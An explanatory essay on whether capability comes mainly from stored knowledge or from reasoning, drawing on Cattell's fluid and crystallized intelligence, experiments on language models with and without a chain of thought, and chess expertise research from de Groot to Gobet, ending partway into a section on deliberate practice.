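# Whether advanced capability comes mainly from accumulated knowledge or from general reasoning

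## What counts as knowledge, what counts as reasoning, and how to compare them

People and machines solve hard problems using both stored knowledge and reasoning. Stored knowledge is the task-relevant facts and methods that a person or system has before meeting the problem. Reasoning is deriving, while working on the problem, something that was not stored in the form needed. Psychologists have tried since the 1940s to separate the two in people, and AI researchers disagree about which contributes more to a capable machine. The answer affects practical decisions, such as how to make an AI system safer. Developers can do this by removing knowledge if the system's skill in a dangerous field rests mostly on what it has stored, but a system that relies mostly on reasoning may be able to work out the missing material again.

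Multiplication shows both sources at work on a single problem. Asked for 12 × 12, an adult who learned the tables up to twelve gives 144 at once. Someone who stopped at ten can multiply 12 by 10, multiply 12 by 2, and add 120 and 24. The answer is the same, but the second route takes longer and offers more places to slip. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* (2021), researchers compared the two routes in children. When the children recalled a product, correct answers took a median of 1.83 seconds and accuracy was 97.8%. When they worked it out, the median was 7.98 seconds and accuracy was 91.5%. (The children presumably had to work out the harder products, so the route alone may not explain the whole gap.)

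Recall also produces its own kind of error. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* (2007) reports that most wrong answers to simple products are multiples of one of the two numbers, such as 28 for 8 × 4. We would expect this if people look up the answer in memory and sometimes retrieve a neighboring entry.

The longer route also combines reasoning with remembered knowledge. The person who splits 12 × 12 remembers that 12 × 10 is 120 and that splitting a number this way is allowed. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) study this dependence on memory in products such as 3 × 17. They had found earlier that a single-digit product automatically brings to mind others that share a digit with it.

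### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell gave the two sources their best-known names in 1943, when he divided adult mental ability into *fluid* and *crystallized* kinds. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is a general power to see relations between things, familiar or not. Cattell thought it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of discrimination "long established in a particular field", which fluid ability first built and which no longer need fresh insight. In a draft, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living process once reached.

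Much of the theory came from Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had been testing patients after brain surgery in Montreal. In September 1941 he told a conference that adult intelligence may consist partly of a "store of solutions" for common problems. Later that month Cattell sent him a draft. Hebb objected that the draft restated his own hypothesis, and Cattell eventually conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of it.

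Hebb was also more explicit about what the store contains. He included methods of approach and ways of seeing things as well as ready answers. He distinguished forming new responses from using those already formed, and rejected the simpler contrast between intelligence and knowledge. Anyone who thinks of knowledge as a list of facts will underestimate how much of an expert's skill could be stored.

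### What a language model is and how it runs

Cattell and Hebb could study only people. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which allow experiments that nobody could run on a person.

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or methods of proof is stored in the weights.

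Developers then train the model further, partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to get models to write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before an answer.

In ordinary use, a model's weights don't change after training. The model makes one pass through the network for each token it writes, so writing a chain of thought gives it more computation. It also lets the model store intermediate results, because every token already written is input to the next pass. *Inference compute* is the computation used for answering, as opposed to training. It grows with the length of the chain of thought, and also when the model makes several attempts and some procedure picks among them.

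Some models let users turn off the chain of thought. Experimenters can then ask the same model the same question with and without thinking, while keeping its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, constant. Experiments on people don't allow that kind of control.

### A definition for machines

In March 2025 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt adapted Cattell's terms to AI. He defined crystallized knowledge as any data that encodes information relevant to the task, whether in a trained network or in a file the system can consult. He defined capacity for thought as the computation available for the problem, together with the procedures that direct its use. Crystallized intelligence, in his terms, is how well the system performs with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a network. Fluid intelligence is how much its performance improves when it uses its full capacity for thought.

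In symbols, let P(K, t) be performance with stored knowledge K and an amount of thinking t:

- crystallized intelligence = P(K, little)
- fluid intelligence = P(K, full) − P(K, little)

For the Go program AlphaGo, fluid intelligence in this sense is the difference between the move its network produces immediately and the play it achieves after searching ahead. Cotton-Barratt wanted the terms partly to describe loops in which AI systems improve themselves, and granted that they are hard to define cleanly for people, who think using concepts they have learned.

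K appears in both lines because fluid intelligence, on this definition, is the gain a system gets from thinking with a particular stock of knowledge. The same thinking could bring a larger or smaller gain if the system knew different things. Cotton-Barratt imagined a system with reasoning far beyond any human's but only the knowledge available in the year 600. Its gain from thinking about a virus would be very different if it also had a modern textbook.

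Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured nearly the same split. They gave 15 models the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, once with instructions to answer immediately and once with a chain of thought. They used accuracy on the immediate answers to measure knowledge and the change after thinking to measure reasoning. Thinking raised average accuracy by 19 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science.

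Thinking can lower accuracy because it can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. In the smallest Qwen model, it corrected 13.8% of all answers and spoiled 17.7%. All 15 models are weak by current standards, so the sizes of the effects are probably out of date. Yang and colleagues argue that in knowledge-heavy subjects, models fail because they lack knowledge, and that reasoning cannot make up for it. Their argument depends on two questionable assumptions, that immediate answers are pure recall and that thinking contributes only reasoning.

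### Cases that blur the line

A language model can reason even when it answers immediately. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the activity inside one of the AI company's models as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The researchers did not find a memorized table of sums. They also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then got from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer.

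In such cases the weights store a method, and the model uses it to work out the answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, found that the model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for "7 + 9" and "two days after Friday".

Thinking can also help a model recall facts it has already stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in different wordings and from both directions. Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Cotton-Barratt's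 definition classes that gain as fluid intelligence, even though the model already had the answer for most of these facts.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's chain of thought with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. The repeated text held no information, so the improvement must come from the additional computation it allowed. Real chains of thought did better still, largely because the model wrote down related facts that helped it reach the right answer. A gain from thinking is therefore an upper limit on what reasoning contributed, and on factual questions the actual contribution may be much smaller.

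Memorized methods raise a different difficulty, because using one can take both knowledge and reasoning. Suppose a student has memorized how proof by induction works: show that a claim holds for 1, then show that if it holds for any number n, it also holds for n + 1. She has never seen a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². She checks that 1 = 1², then adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² and gets (n + 1)², which completes the proof. She reasoned, because she derived the proof herself, but without the memorized method she might have had no idea where to start.

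John Horn, Cattell's student, used a puzzle to make a related distinction. Of 100 hospital patients, an even number have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? With school algebra, the one-legged patients wear x shoes and the rest wear 100 − x, for a total of 100. A child without algebra might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, like the one-legged patients, and reach 100 that way. Horn classified solutions by where the method came from, so he called the algebraic one crystallized, because the solver learned algebra in school. Cotton-Barratt's definition depends instead on how much thinking the answer takes, so if carrying out the algebra takes time, the resulting gain counts as fluid.

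A rule of thumb about where to look is stored knowledge, but it yields no answer by itself, and its value depends on how much search is possible. Suppose a lock has 1,000 possible codes, and someone knows that the owner chose one of ten particular dates. With no tries, this knowledge is useless. With ten tries, it raises the chance of opening the lock from 1% to 100%. With 1,000 tries, it only saves time, because trying every code would open the lock anyway.

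Some skills are first reasoned out and later become automatic, which is what Cattell meant by crystallized ability. In the training experiment in *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children* (2018), multiplication practice raised the share of problems that children solved by recall from 18.75% to 37.5%, while the share they worked out fell from about 76% to 60%.

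In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out the intermediate steps, in the style of 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. They gradually removed the steps during training until only the question and answer remained. The network ended with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. A comparable network trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1%, and a larger one did no better.

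Bai and colleagues found that the successful network multiplied pairs of digits early in its computation, kept the results, and collected the relevant ones for each digit of the answer, rather than memorizing tens of millions of products. This skill is crystallized by Cotton-Barratt's definition, since it needs no thinking time, but the network is also reasoning every time it runs if reasoning means deriving something not already stored.

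Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, respond to this problem by replacing the sharp boundary with a continuum, based on how much the solver must transform information to reach the answer. "What is the capital of Texas?" would sit near one end, the Dallas question a little further along, and a long calculation near the other end. When they prompted 16 models to write a chain of thought, scores on tasks toward the reasoning end rose in 14 models, and scores on tasks toward the knowledge end rose in 9. These results fit the idea that thinking matters more when there is more to transform, and the finding that it sometimes helps with plain facts too.

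In all these cases, the boundary between knowledge and reasoning depends on what is held fixed. If the weights are fixed and only the amount of thinking varies, every gain looks like reasoning, including the recovery of a stored fact. Varying the weights while the amount of thinking stays fixed makes every gain look like knowledge, even if reinforcement learning taught the model to check its work. The boundary also depends on timing, since a proof that took a mathematician a month of reasoning is part of her stored knowledge a few months later. There is probably no single correct choice of what to hold fixed, but a claim that an ability is "mostly knowledge" means little until the person making it says what they chose.

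### Three questions inside "mainly"

Agreeing on definitions would not settle whether capability comes *mainly* from knowledge or from reasoning, because "mainly" can refer to at least three questions. A psychologist may want to know why one person or model does better than another. A developer worried about misuse wants to know what an agent could no longer do without its knowledge or without its reasoning. A developer with a budget wants to know how much a little more of each would improve capability. The answers can differ even for the same system.

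Suppose an agent's chance of success at a task depends on whether it has the relevant knowledge and whether it can reason at length.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowledge | 10% | 20% |
| With knowledge | 40% | 90% |

Having both knowledge and reasoning raises the success rate by 80 percentage points over having neither, but knowledge's share of that gain depends only on which is added first. If knowledge is added first, success rises from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 points, and reasoning then adds 50. If reasoning is added first, it adds only 10 points, and knowledge then adds 70. Knowledge's share is therefore 37.5% in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

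One can average over the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. Knowledge then gets (30 + 70) / 2 = 50 points and reasoning gets (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. These add up to 80, and the method treats both sources alike. But knowledge alone adds 30 points and reasoning alone adds 10, so the other 40 appear only when the agent has both. Averaging assigns 20 of those to each source. Nothing in the task requires an even split, since all 40 would be lost if either source were missing. When two sources interact like this, the share assigned to each depends partly on the choice of accounting method.

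The size of the interaction also depends on the units. In ratios, knowledge alone multiplies the chance of success by four and reasoning alone doubles it. If these effects were independent, together they would raise it to 80%, which is close to the actual 90%, so the two contributions look nearly separate. In percentage points, half of the gain appears only when both are present.

Yang and colleagues' measurement and Cotton-Barratt's definitions both start with a system that already has its knowledge and then add thinking. An experimenter who applied either to the invented agent would attribute 50 points to reasoning, including all 40 of the joint points. An experimenter who gave an uninformed agent unlimited time to think and then handed it a textbook would attribute 70 points to knowledge. Neither would be wrong, because the split depends on whether knowledge or thinking is added first.

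Whether knowledge or reasoning explains the differences between agents depends on which agents are compared. Suppose everyone in one group reasons well, but only half have the relevant knowledge. Those with the knowledge succeed at a task 90% of the time and the rest 20%, so knowledge accounts for the whole difference. In a second group attempting the same task, everyone has the knowledge, but only half reason well. The good reasoners succeed 90% of the time and the rest 40%, so reasoning accounts for the whole difference. A study showing that experts differ from one another mainly in what they know would therefore not show that reasoning contributes little to their performance, because they may all reason well enough.

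Removing each source from the agent that has both gives different figures again. Success falls by 70 points without knowledge and by 50 without reasoning. These losses add up to 120 points, more than the 80 there were to divide, because the joint 40 points require both sources and so are counted in both losses. A large loss from removing one source is therefore compatible with a large loss from removing the other.

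Hebb's patients showed that the timing of the removal also matters. Brown describes a man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe to surgery at 22. He later scored well above average on language tests and below average on tests that did not depend on language. Hebb argued that vocabulary can survive an injury in adulthood that damages other abilities, whereas injury around birth tends to reduce both. His theory explains the difference, because an adult who loses the power to form new solutions still has the old ones, while a child who loses it never builds them up.

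The budget question needs more than four cases, since developers usually add a bit of something rather than all of it. Suppose knowledge k and reasoning r can each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose the simplest formula that fits the four corners of the table:

success = 10 + 30k + 10r + 40kr

An extra unit of knowledge then adds 30 + 40r points, and an extra unit of reasoning adds 10 + 40k, so each source becomes more valuable as the other grows. A system with k = 0.9 and r = 0.2 succeeds 46.2% of the time. Raising its knowledge by 0.1 adds 3.8 points, and raising its reasoning by 0.1 adds 4.6. Reasoning gives this system the larger gain even though knowledge has the larger share on the averaged count and causes the larger loss when removed. Improving knowledge first would still be the better choice for this system if a step of knowledge took less than about 83% of the resources needed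 for an equal step of reasoning.

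## How human experts combine recognition with thinking ahead

Psychologists can't remove a human expert's knowledge or reasoning separately, as we can with an invented agent, so they have had to separate the two indirectly. Much of that work uses chess. A strong player may pick a good move because the position resembles ones she already knows. She may also find it by *search*, which means imagining moves and replies and comparing where they lead. Competitive players are rated on a common scale, Elo, and their ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose. An ordinary club player might have 1,600 points, masters start at about 2,200, and later estimates put the best players of the 1940s at almost 2,700.

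### De Groot's grandmasters and the five-second board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position and asked them to find the best move while thinking aloud. Some of them were among the best in the world, but he found no clear difference between these players and ordinary good ones in how far ahead they looked. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that masters in his study searched through about as many possibilities as weaker players, and perhaps fewer. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. But masters were very good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones.

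De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and weaker players did much worse.

William Chase and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player (Class A) and a beginner. They took positions with 24 to 26 pieces from published games, showed each one for five seconds, and counted the pieces each player put back correctly. They then did the same with the pieces placed at random.

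| Pieces replaced correctly | Beginner | Class A player | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions | about 4 | about 8 | about 16 |
| Scrambled positions | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The master's advantage disappeared on the scrambled boards, so a better general memory can't explain it. He did worse than de Groot's masters on the real positions, probably because some of these came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions he replaced 81% of the pieces, against 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognized four of the nine games within a second but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he must have been using something smaller than a whole remembered game.

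To find these smaller units, Chase and Simon videotaped the players and timed when they placed each piece. Players put pieces down in bursts, with pauses between them. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds usually defended one another, stood on neighboring squares, or shared a color and type. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related in these ways about as often as expected by chance. Chase and Simon called each burst a *chunk*, a familiar pattern that a player remembers and recognizes as one unit. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one color.

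The master's first chunk on each middle-game board averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Chase and Simon had expected the master's chunks to be larger, but they had also expected all three players to recall the same number of chunks, since short-term memory holds only a few items. Instead, the master recalled 7.7 chunks per board, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. The master may have grouped his chunks into larger ones, or filled gaps using his knowledge of where pieces usually stand. De Groot had pointed out that a player could get over 44% of a position right by setting up the average position from master games. Recall scores therefore reflect a player's general knowledge of chess as well as what he saw on the board, though both depend on stored knowledge.

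### From a familiar pattern to a move

Rebuilding positions is not playing chess, and Chase and Simon needed an account of how chunks help a player to choose a move. Their *chunking theory* works as follows:

1. The player looks at a piece, and memory compares the pieces around it with stored patterns.
2. If there is a match, a label for the chunk goes into short-term memory. The contents stay in long-term memory, so one label can stand for five pieces.
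3. The chunk brings a possible move to mind. A pawn that no other pawn can defend, for example, may suggest putting a knight on the square in front of it.
4. The player makes the move in imagination.
5. The imagined position contains patterns of its own, which suggest the next moves, and the search continues.

The psychologist Dennis Holding, the most persistent critic of Chase and Simon's theory, took it to mean that masters play better simply because they recognize better first moves. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that Chase and Simon had described recognition at every step of the search. On their reading, players use stored patterns to find moves and search to test them.

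Some of the best evidence that familiar patterns guide chess players' search comes from positions where those patterns lead players to a slower win. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, one short but unusual and the other longer but familiar. The masters usually chose the longer one. A player who generated moves from the rules alone would have no reason to prefer the familiar one.

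### How many patterns a master knows

The usual estimate is that a chess master knows 50,000 chunks, or familiar clusters of pieces, which is about the number of words in a college-educated person's vocabulary. It comes from a computer simulation that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin published in 1973. Their program looked at one piece after another, tried to recognize the cluster around it, and stored labels for up to seven clusters. It then decoded the labels to rebuild the board, with an accuracy of up to 73% according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Extrapolating from its performance, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match a master.

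Holding thought this was far too many. If one chunk could stand for the same formation in either color and anywhere on the board, a master would need far fewer. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested the idea by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. A mirror image keeps every attack and defense but moves the pieces to other squares, so chunks that stored only relations would work just as well. When the experimenters swapped left and right, masters' recall fell from 77.3% to 62.9% and Class A players' from 34.5% to 27.5%. Recall fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points across all players, and by 11.4 points for a program whose chunks all included exact squares.

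That is good evidence that chunks usually include location. The evidence that they include color is weaker. Swapping the top and bottom of the board gives White's formations to Black and vice versa, but it made no reliable difference to the players.

The well-known figure of 50,000 chunks is also imprecise, and is best read as "tens of thousands". In Gobet and Simon's simulation, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of the chunks added the same amount to recall. If ten times as many chunks raised recall by 20 points, for example, a 6-point error in measuring a master's recall would double or halve the estimate.

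Holding was also right that masters store new information faster than the theory's figure of about eight seconds per chunk, and that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to hold much of what masters know about a position. The chunks were small partly because a player can pick up only so many pieces in one hand. When players rebuilt positions on a computer instead, the largest chunks of the strongest players averaged up to 17 pieces.

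Gobet and Simon's *template theory* deals with both problems. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and some open slots, which the player can quickly fill with details of the current position. A template might describe the typical position from a certain opening, and it also leads to plans, likely moves and a judgment of who stands better. Learning one may take hours, and according to the theory, masters know several thousand.

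### What masters recall from scrambled boards

Chess experts keep a small advantage in recalling random positions, although many textbooks took from Chase and Simon's experiment that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw scrambled boards for up to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the only exception was Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the strongest players would come up about once in 600 tries. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect so small an effect.

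Chess players rated 400 points higher recall about five more pieces from real positions, but only about one more from scrambled boards. Guessing probably doesn't explain the extra piece on scrambled boards, since masters made no more wrong placements than weaker players in the experiments where Gobet and Simon could count them.

The effect extends beyond chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found 55 experiments with chess players, musicians, programmers, athletes and others, and experts recalled random material better in 49 of them. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall of random material averaged 0.41. But small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for that lowers the correlation to 0.29, which means expertise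 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in recall. The correlation was highest in music, at 0.69, perhaps because the musicians had to remember just five notes, each in one of nine places, which leaves less room for randomness.

The size of the effect matters for theories of expertise. If masters remembered positions only through high-level descriptions, such as "a quiet Italian opening with pressure on the light squares", scrambling the pieces should remove their whole advantage, because no such description fits a random board. Memory for small chunks would preserve some of the advantage, because a few familiar chunks appear on random boards by chance.

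Suppose a chessboard with randomly placed pieces has six white pawns. The chance that two particular squares both hold one is (6 × 5) / (64 × 63), or about 1 in 134, so a player who knows 300 such pairs can expect to find about two of them on the board. The chance that all six pawns form one particular structure is about 1 in 75 million, so even a player who knows thousands of six-pawn structures would almost never find one.

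Chunks may not explain the masters' whole advantage. In Gobet and Simon's mirror-image study, players sometimes recalled groups of six or seven pieces from scrambled boards, and not all of these groups were familiar patterns that had appeared by chance. Players may have remembered some by describing them, for example as three white pawns on a diagonal. Masters also know the board itself better than novices do, and can more reliably tell the color of a square from its name.

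### How far ahead strong players look

De Groot had tested very few players below grandmaster level, so he could easily have missed a small difference in search between skill levels. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. They thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about one of de Groot's own positions. Search depth is measured in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn.

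| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2,200–2,450 | 2,000–2,200 | 1,800–2,000 | 1,600–1,800 |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| First moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before searching | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Masters and Class A players examined almost the same number of positions, but masters examined about 18 for each first move they considered and Class A players about 9. Average search depth rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness had found in 1981. De Groot was therefore right that strong players don't examine many more positions, but they do look somewhat deeper.

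The deepest line, 23 half-moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that this player kept going until he reached a very simple endgame because he couldn't judge the positions he was imagining. A player who knew more could have judged an earlier position and stopped there.

Knowledge can therefore make a search longer or shorter. Patterns that suggest moves save effort and make it easier to search deeper, while patterns that supply a judgment remove the need to search further. This might explain why Saariluoma found that players rated around 2,200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23, and less deeply. But a theory that allows both effects can fit almost any result unless it also predicts which effect will be stronger. Gobet later built a simulation to test this, and average depth followed a power function of skill, increasing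 even at the highest levels. Saariluoma's evidence for a decline at the top comes from only two players, so it is hard to say whether the simulation was wrong.

Gobet also checked how much of the difference in move quality search could explain. Players' ratings accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of their chosen moves, and still accounted for 17.6% after he controlled for the number of positions searched and the average and maximum depth of search. The amount of search therefore doesn't fully explain why stronger players choose better moves. Recognition is the obvious candidate for the rest, though Gobet didn't measure it in these players.

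### Playing with little time to think

Another way to compare recognition with looking ahead is to reduce the time players have to search. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had far less time per move than in a tournament, yet he played only slightly below his usual rating. They concluded that recognition contributes more than looking ahead. In a later count that included four more matches, his median performance rating was 2,682. That is about the level of de Groot's six grandmasters, who had ratings between 2,560 and 2,690 in their best years, according to retrospective estimates.

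Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed the conclusion in 2003. They used a strong chess program to look for blunders in games that top grandmasters played at different speeds. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst called this increase substantial and took it as evidence for the importance of search. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. He argued that if search were the key to skill, a sixfold cut in thinking time should raise blunders by more than the observed 36.5%.

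He overlooks how quickly a search grows. A player who considers three moves at every turn must examine three times as many positions to look one half-move further. Cutting the time to a sixth therefore reduces the depth by only about 1.6 half-moves (log 6 / log 3), so even a player who relied heavily on search might lose only a moderate amount of strength. Neither side had predicted a number, and the blunder rates fit both views. The program also counted only large errors, although top players may lose more games because small errors add up.

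The result with Kasparov has a similar limit. It shows that a chess player can keep much of his skill with little time to search. But Kasparov could still look a few moves ahead on each board, and he would have used recognition to choose which moves to examine, so the result doesn't show how well he would have played with no search at all.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is so complicated that researchers have had trouble predicting individual players' moves with a model, so they must rely on what players say about their own thinking. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, enough that planning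 ahead helps.

The model of a player first computes a quick score for a position by counting certain small patterns, such as pieces lined up toward four in a row, and weighting each kind. It then builds a tree of possible moves and replies, always extending the line of play that looks best so far and dropping moves with low scores. To imitate human lapses, it randomly leaves some patterns out of the count on each turn.

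The researchers fitted the model separately to the moves of each of 40 people. It then correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves they had not used for fitting, far more than random choice among the empty squares would. People who knew the game could hardly tell its play from a human's, and were right only 55.4% of the time. Its search also partly predicted how long people would think and which squares they would look at.

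The fitted settings give three measures of a player. *Planning depth* is the length of the line of moves that the model considers best for both sides. The *feature drop rate* is the share of patterns the player overlooks. *Heuristic quality* is how closely the quick score matches a position's true value. Of the three, it is the closest to stored knowledge of what matters in the game.

Thirty newcomers then played five sessions against computer opponents and improved by 90 Elo points, with a standard error of 26. Planning depth rose by about one step over the five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the improvement to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Heuristic quality fell slightly, at a cost of about 7 points. (These figures add up to 75, so the model leaves some of the improvement unexplained.)

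The pattern was similar among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones. From their first 20 games to games 81 to 100, they gained about 90 points and came to plan almost one step further ahead. Their heuristic quality also improved, unlike that of the laboratory players. The laboratory players may have had little left to learn about which patterns matter, since they started at 0.530 on this measure, compared with 0.479 for the phone players.

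Researchers infer planning depth from people's moves, and the absolute numbers are probably too high. The model estimates that people plan four to six steps ahead, which is more than they report, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A rule that stops the search earlier lowers the estimates, but depth still increases with experience.

### Whether recognition makes the deeper planning possible

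De Groot's grandmasters hardly searched more than weaker players, while these newcomers planned deeper within five sessions. The two results are easier to reconcile if the newcomers planned deeper because they had become better at recognizing patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose roughly this explanation, in which experienced players see the relevant patterns more clearly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead.

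Two of their findings support it. In a memory test, stronger players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Players also moved faster in later sessions even as their planning depth rose, so they must have become more efficient. But these findings don't show that recognition came first, because planning many moves ahead might teach people to see the patterns. To find out, researchers could train some players only to spot patterns, then measure how deeply they plan when they play.

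Another of their experiments shows that planning deeper doesn't help much by itself. Thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned deeper but didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which canceled the benefit of deeper planning.

How the 90 points are divided also depends on what counts as recognition. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of them to attention, but noticing that three pieces stand in a row is close to what Chase and Simon meant by recognizing a chunk. If those 46 points are counted as recognition, then recognition contributed more than planning did, even though the players' knowledge of which patterns matter did not improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect such knowledge to matter more in chess, where many important patterns are far from obvious.

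A recent study of chess beginners also favors recognition. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 students with 6 to 24 months of basic training. Recall of real positions accounted for 35% of the variation in the students' estimated ratings, while performance on a planning puzzle with stacked discs did not predict their ratings. But the puzzle doesn't involve chess, so the result doesn't show how much the students gained from looking ahead on the board.

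The evidence hardest to reconcile with the recognition account is an experiment that Holding and Robert Reynolds published in 1982. After a few seconds' viewing, strong players recalled partly randomized chess positions no better than weak players did, but they were still better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon answer that familiar patterns can appear a few moves into the search even if the starting position has none, so a memory test on the starting position misses them. The small advantage on scrambled boards makes this explanation more plausible, but confirming it would require testing what players recognize in the positions they imagine. Until then, some of the masters' advantage in unfamiliar positions may come from better reasoning.

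## What explains differences in human ability: practice, general ability and culture

Strong chess players recognize more patterns than weak ones and look somewhat further ahead, but this doesn't explain how they became strong. They may have practiced more, or they may have learned more from the same practice because they reasoned better to begin with. Most research on this question compares people with one another, so it can't measure how much of any one person's skill depends on stored knowledge.

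Around 1980, William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson trained a college student to repeat back strings of random digits. He began with an ordinary span of 7 digits and reached 79 after more than 200 hours. He was a keen runner and remembered digits by turning them into race times, so that 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, his span dropped back to about six, so his skill rested almost entirely on stored knowledge. But if a hundred students had trained for the same 200 hours and ended with spans between 60 and 90, the amount of practice would explain none of the differences among them.

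Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, treat it as settled that training can enormously improve a person's performance. The dispute is about how much differences in training explain why some people become more skilled than others.

### The dispute over deliberate practice

In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences in performance largely reflect *deliberate practice*, in which a teacher picks out something the student could improve and sets an exercise for it. A music student, for example, tries to produce the sound she has in mind, hears at once how far off she is, and tries again. The best musicians the researchers studied had practiced alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands of hours more than less accomplished ones.

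Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the proposal by pooling 88 studies in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). They counted as practice any structured activity designed to improve performance, and calculated how much of the *variance* in performance (a measure of how widely people differ) it could account for. This share is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so if the correlation is 0.5, practice accounts for 25% of the variance. They revised their figures slightly in a *Corrigendum* (2018).

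| Variance accounted for by practice | 2014 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

For all domains together the revised figure was 14%. It doesn't mean that practice produced 14% of anyone's skill.

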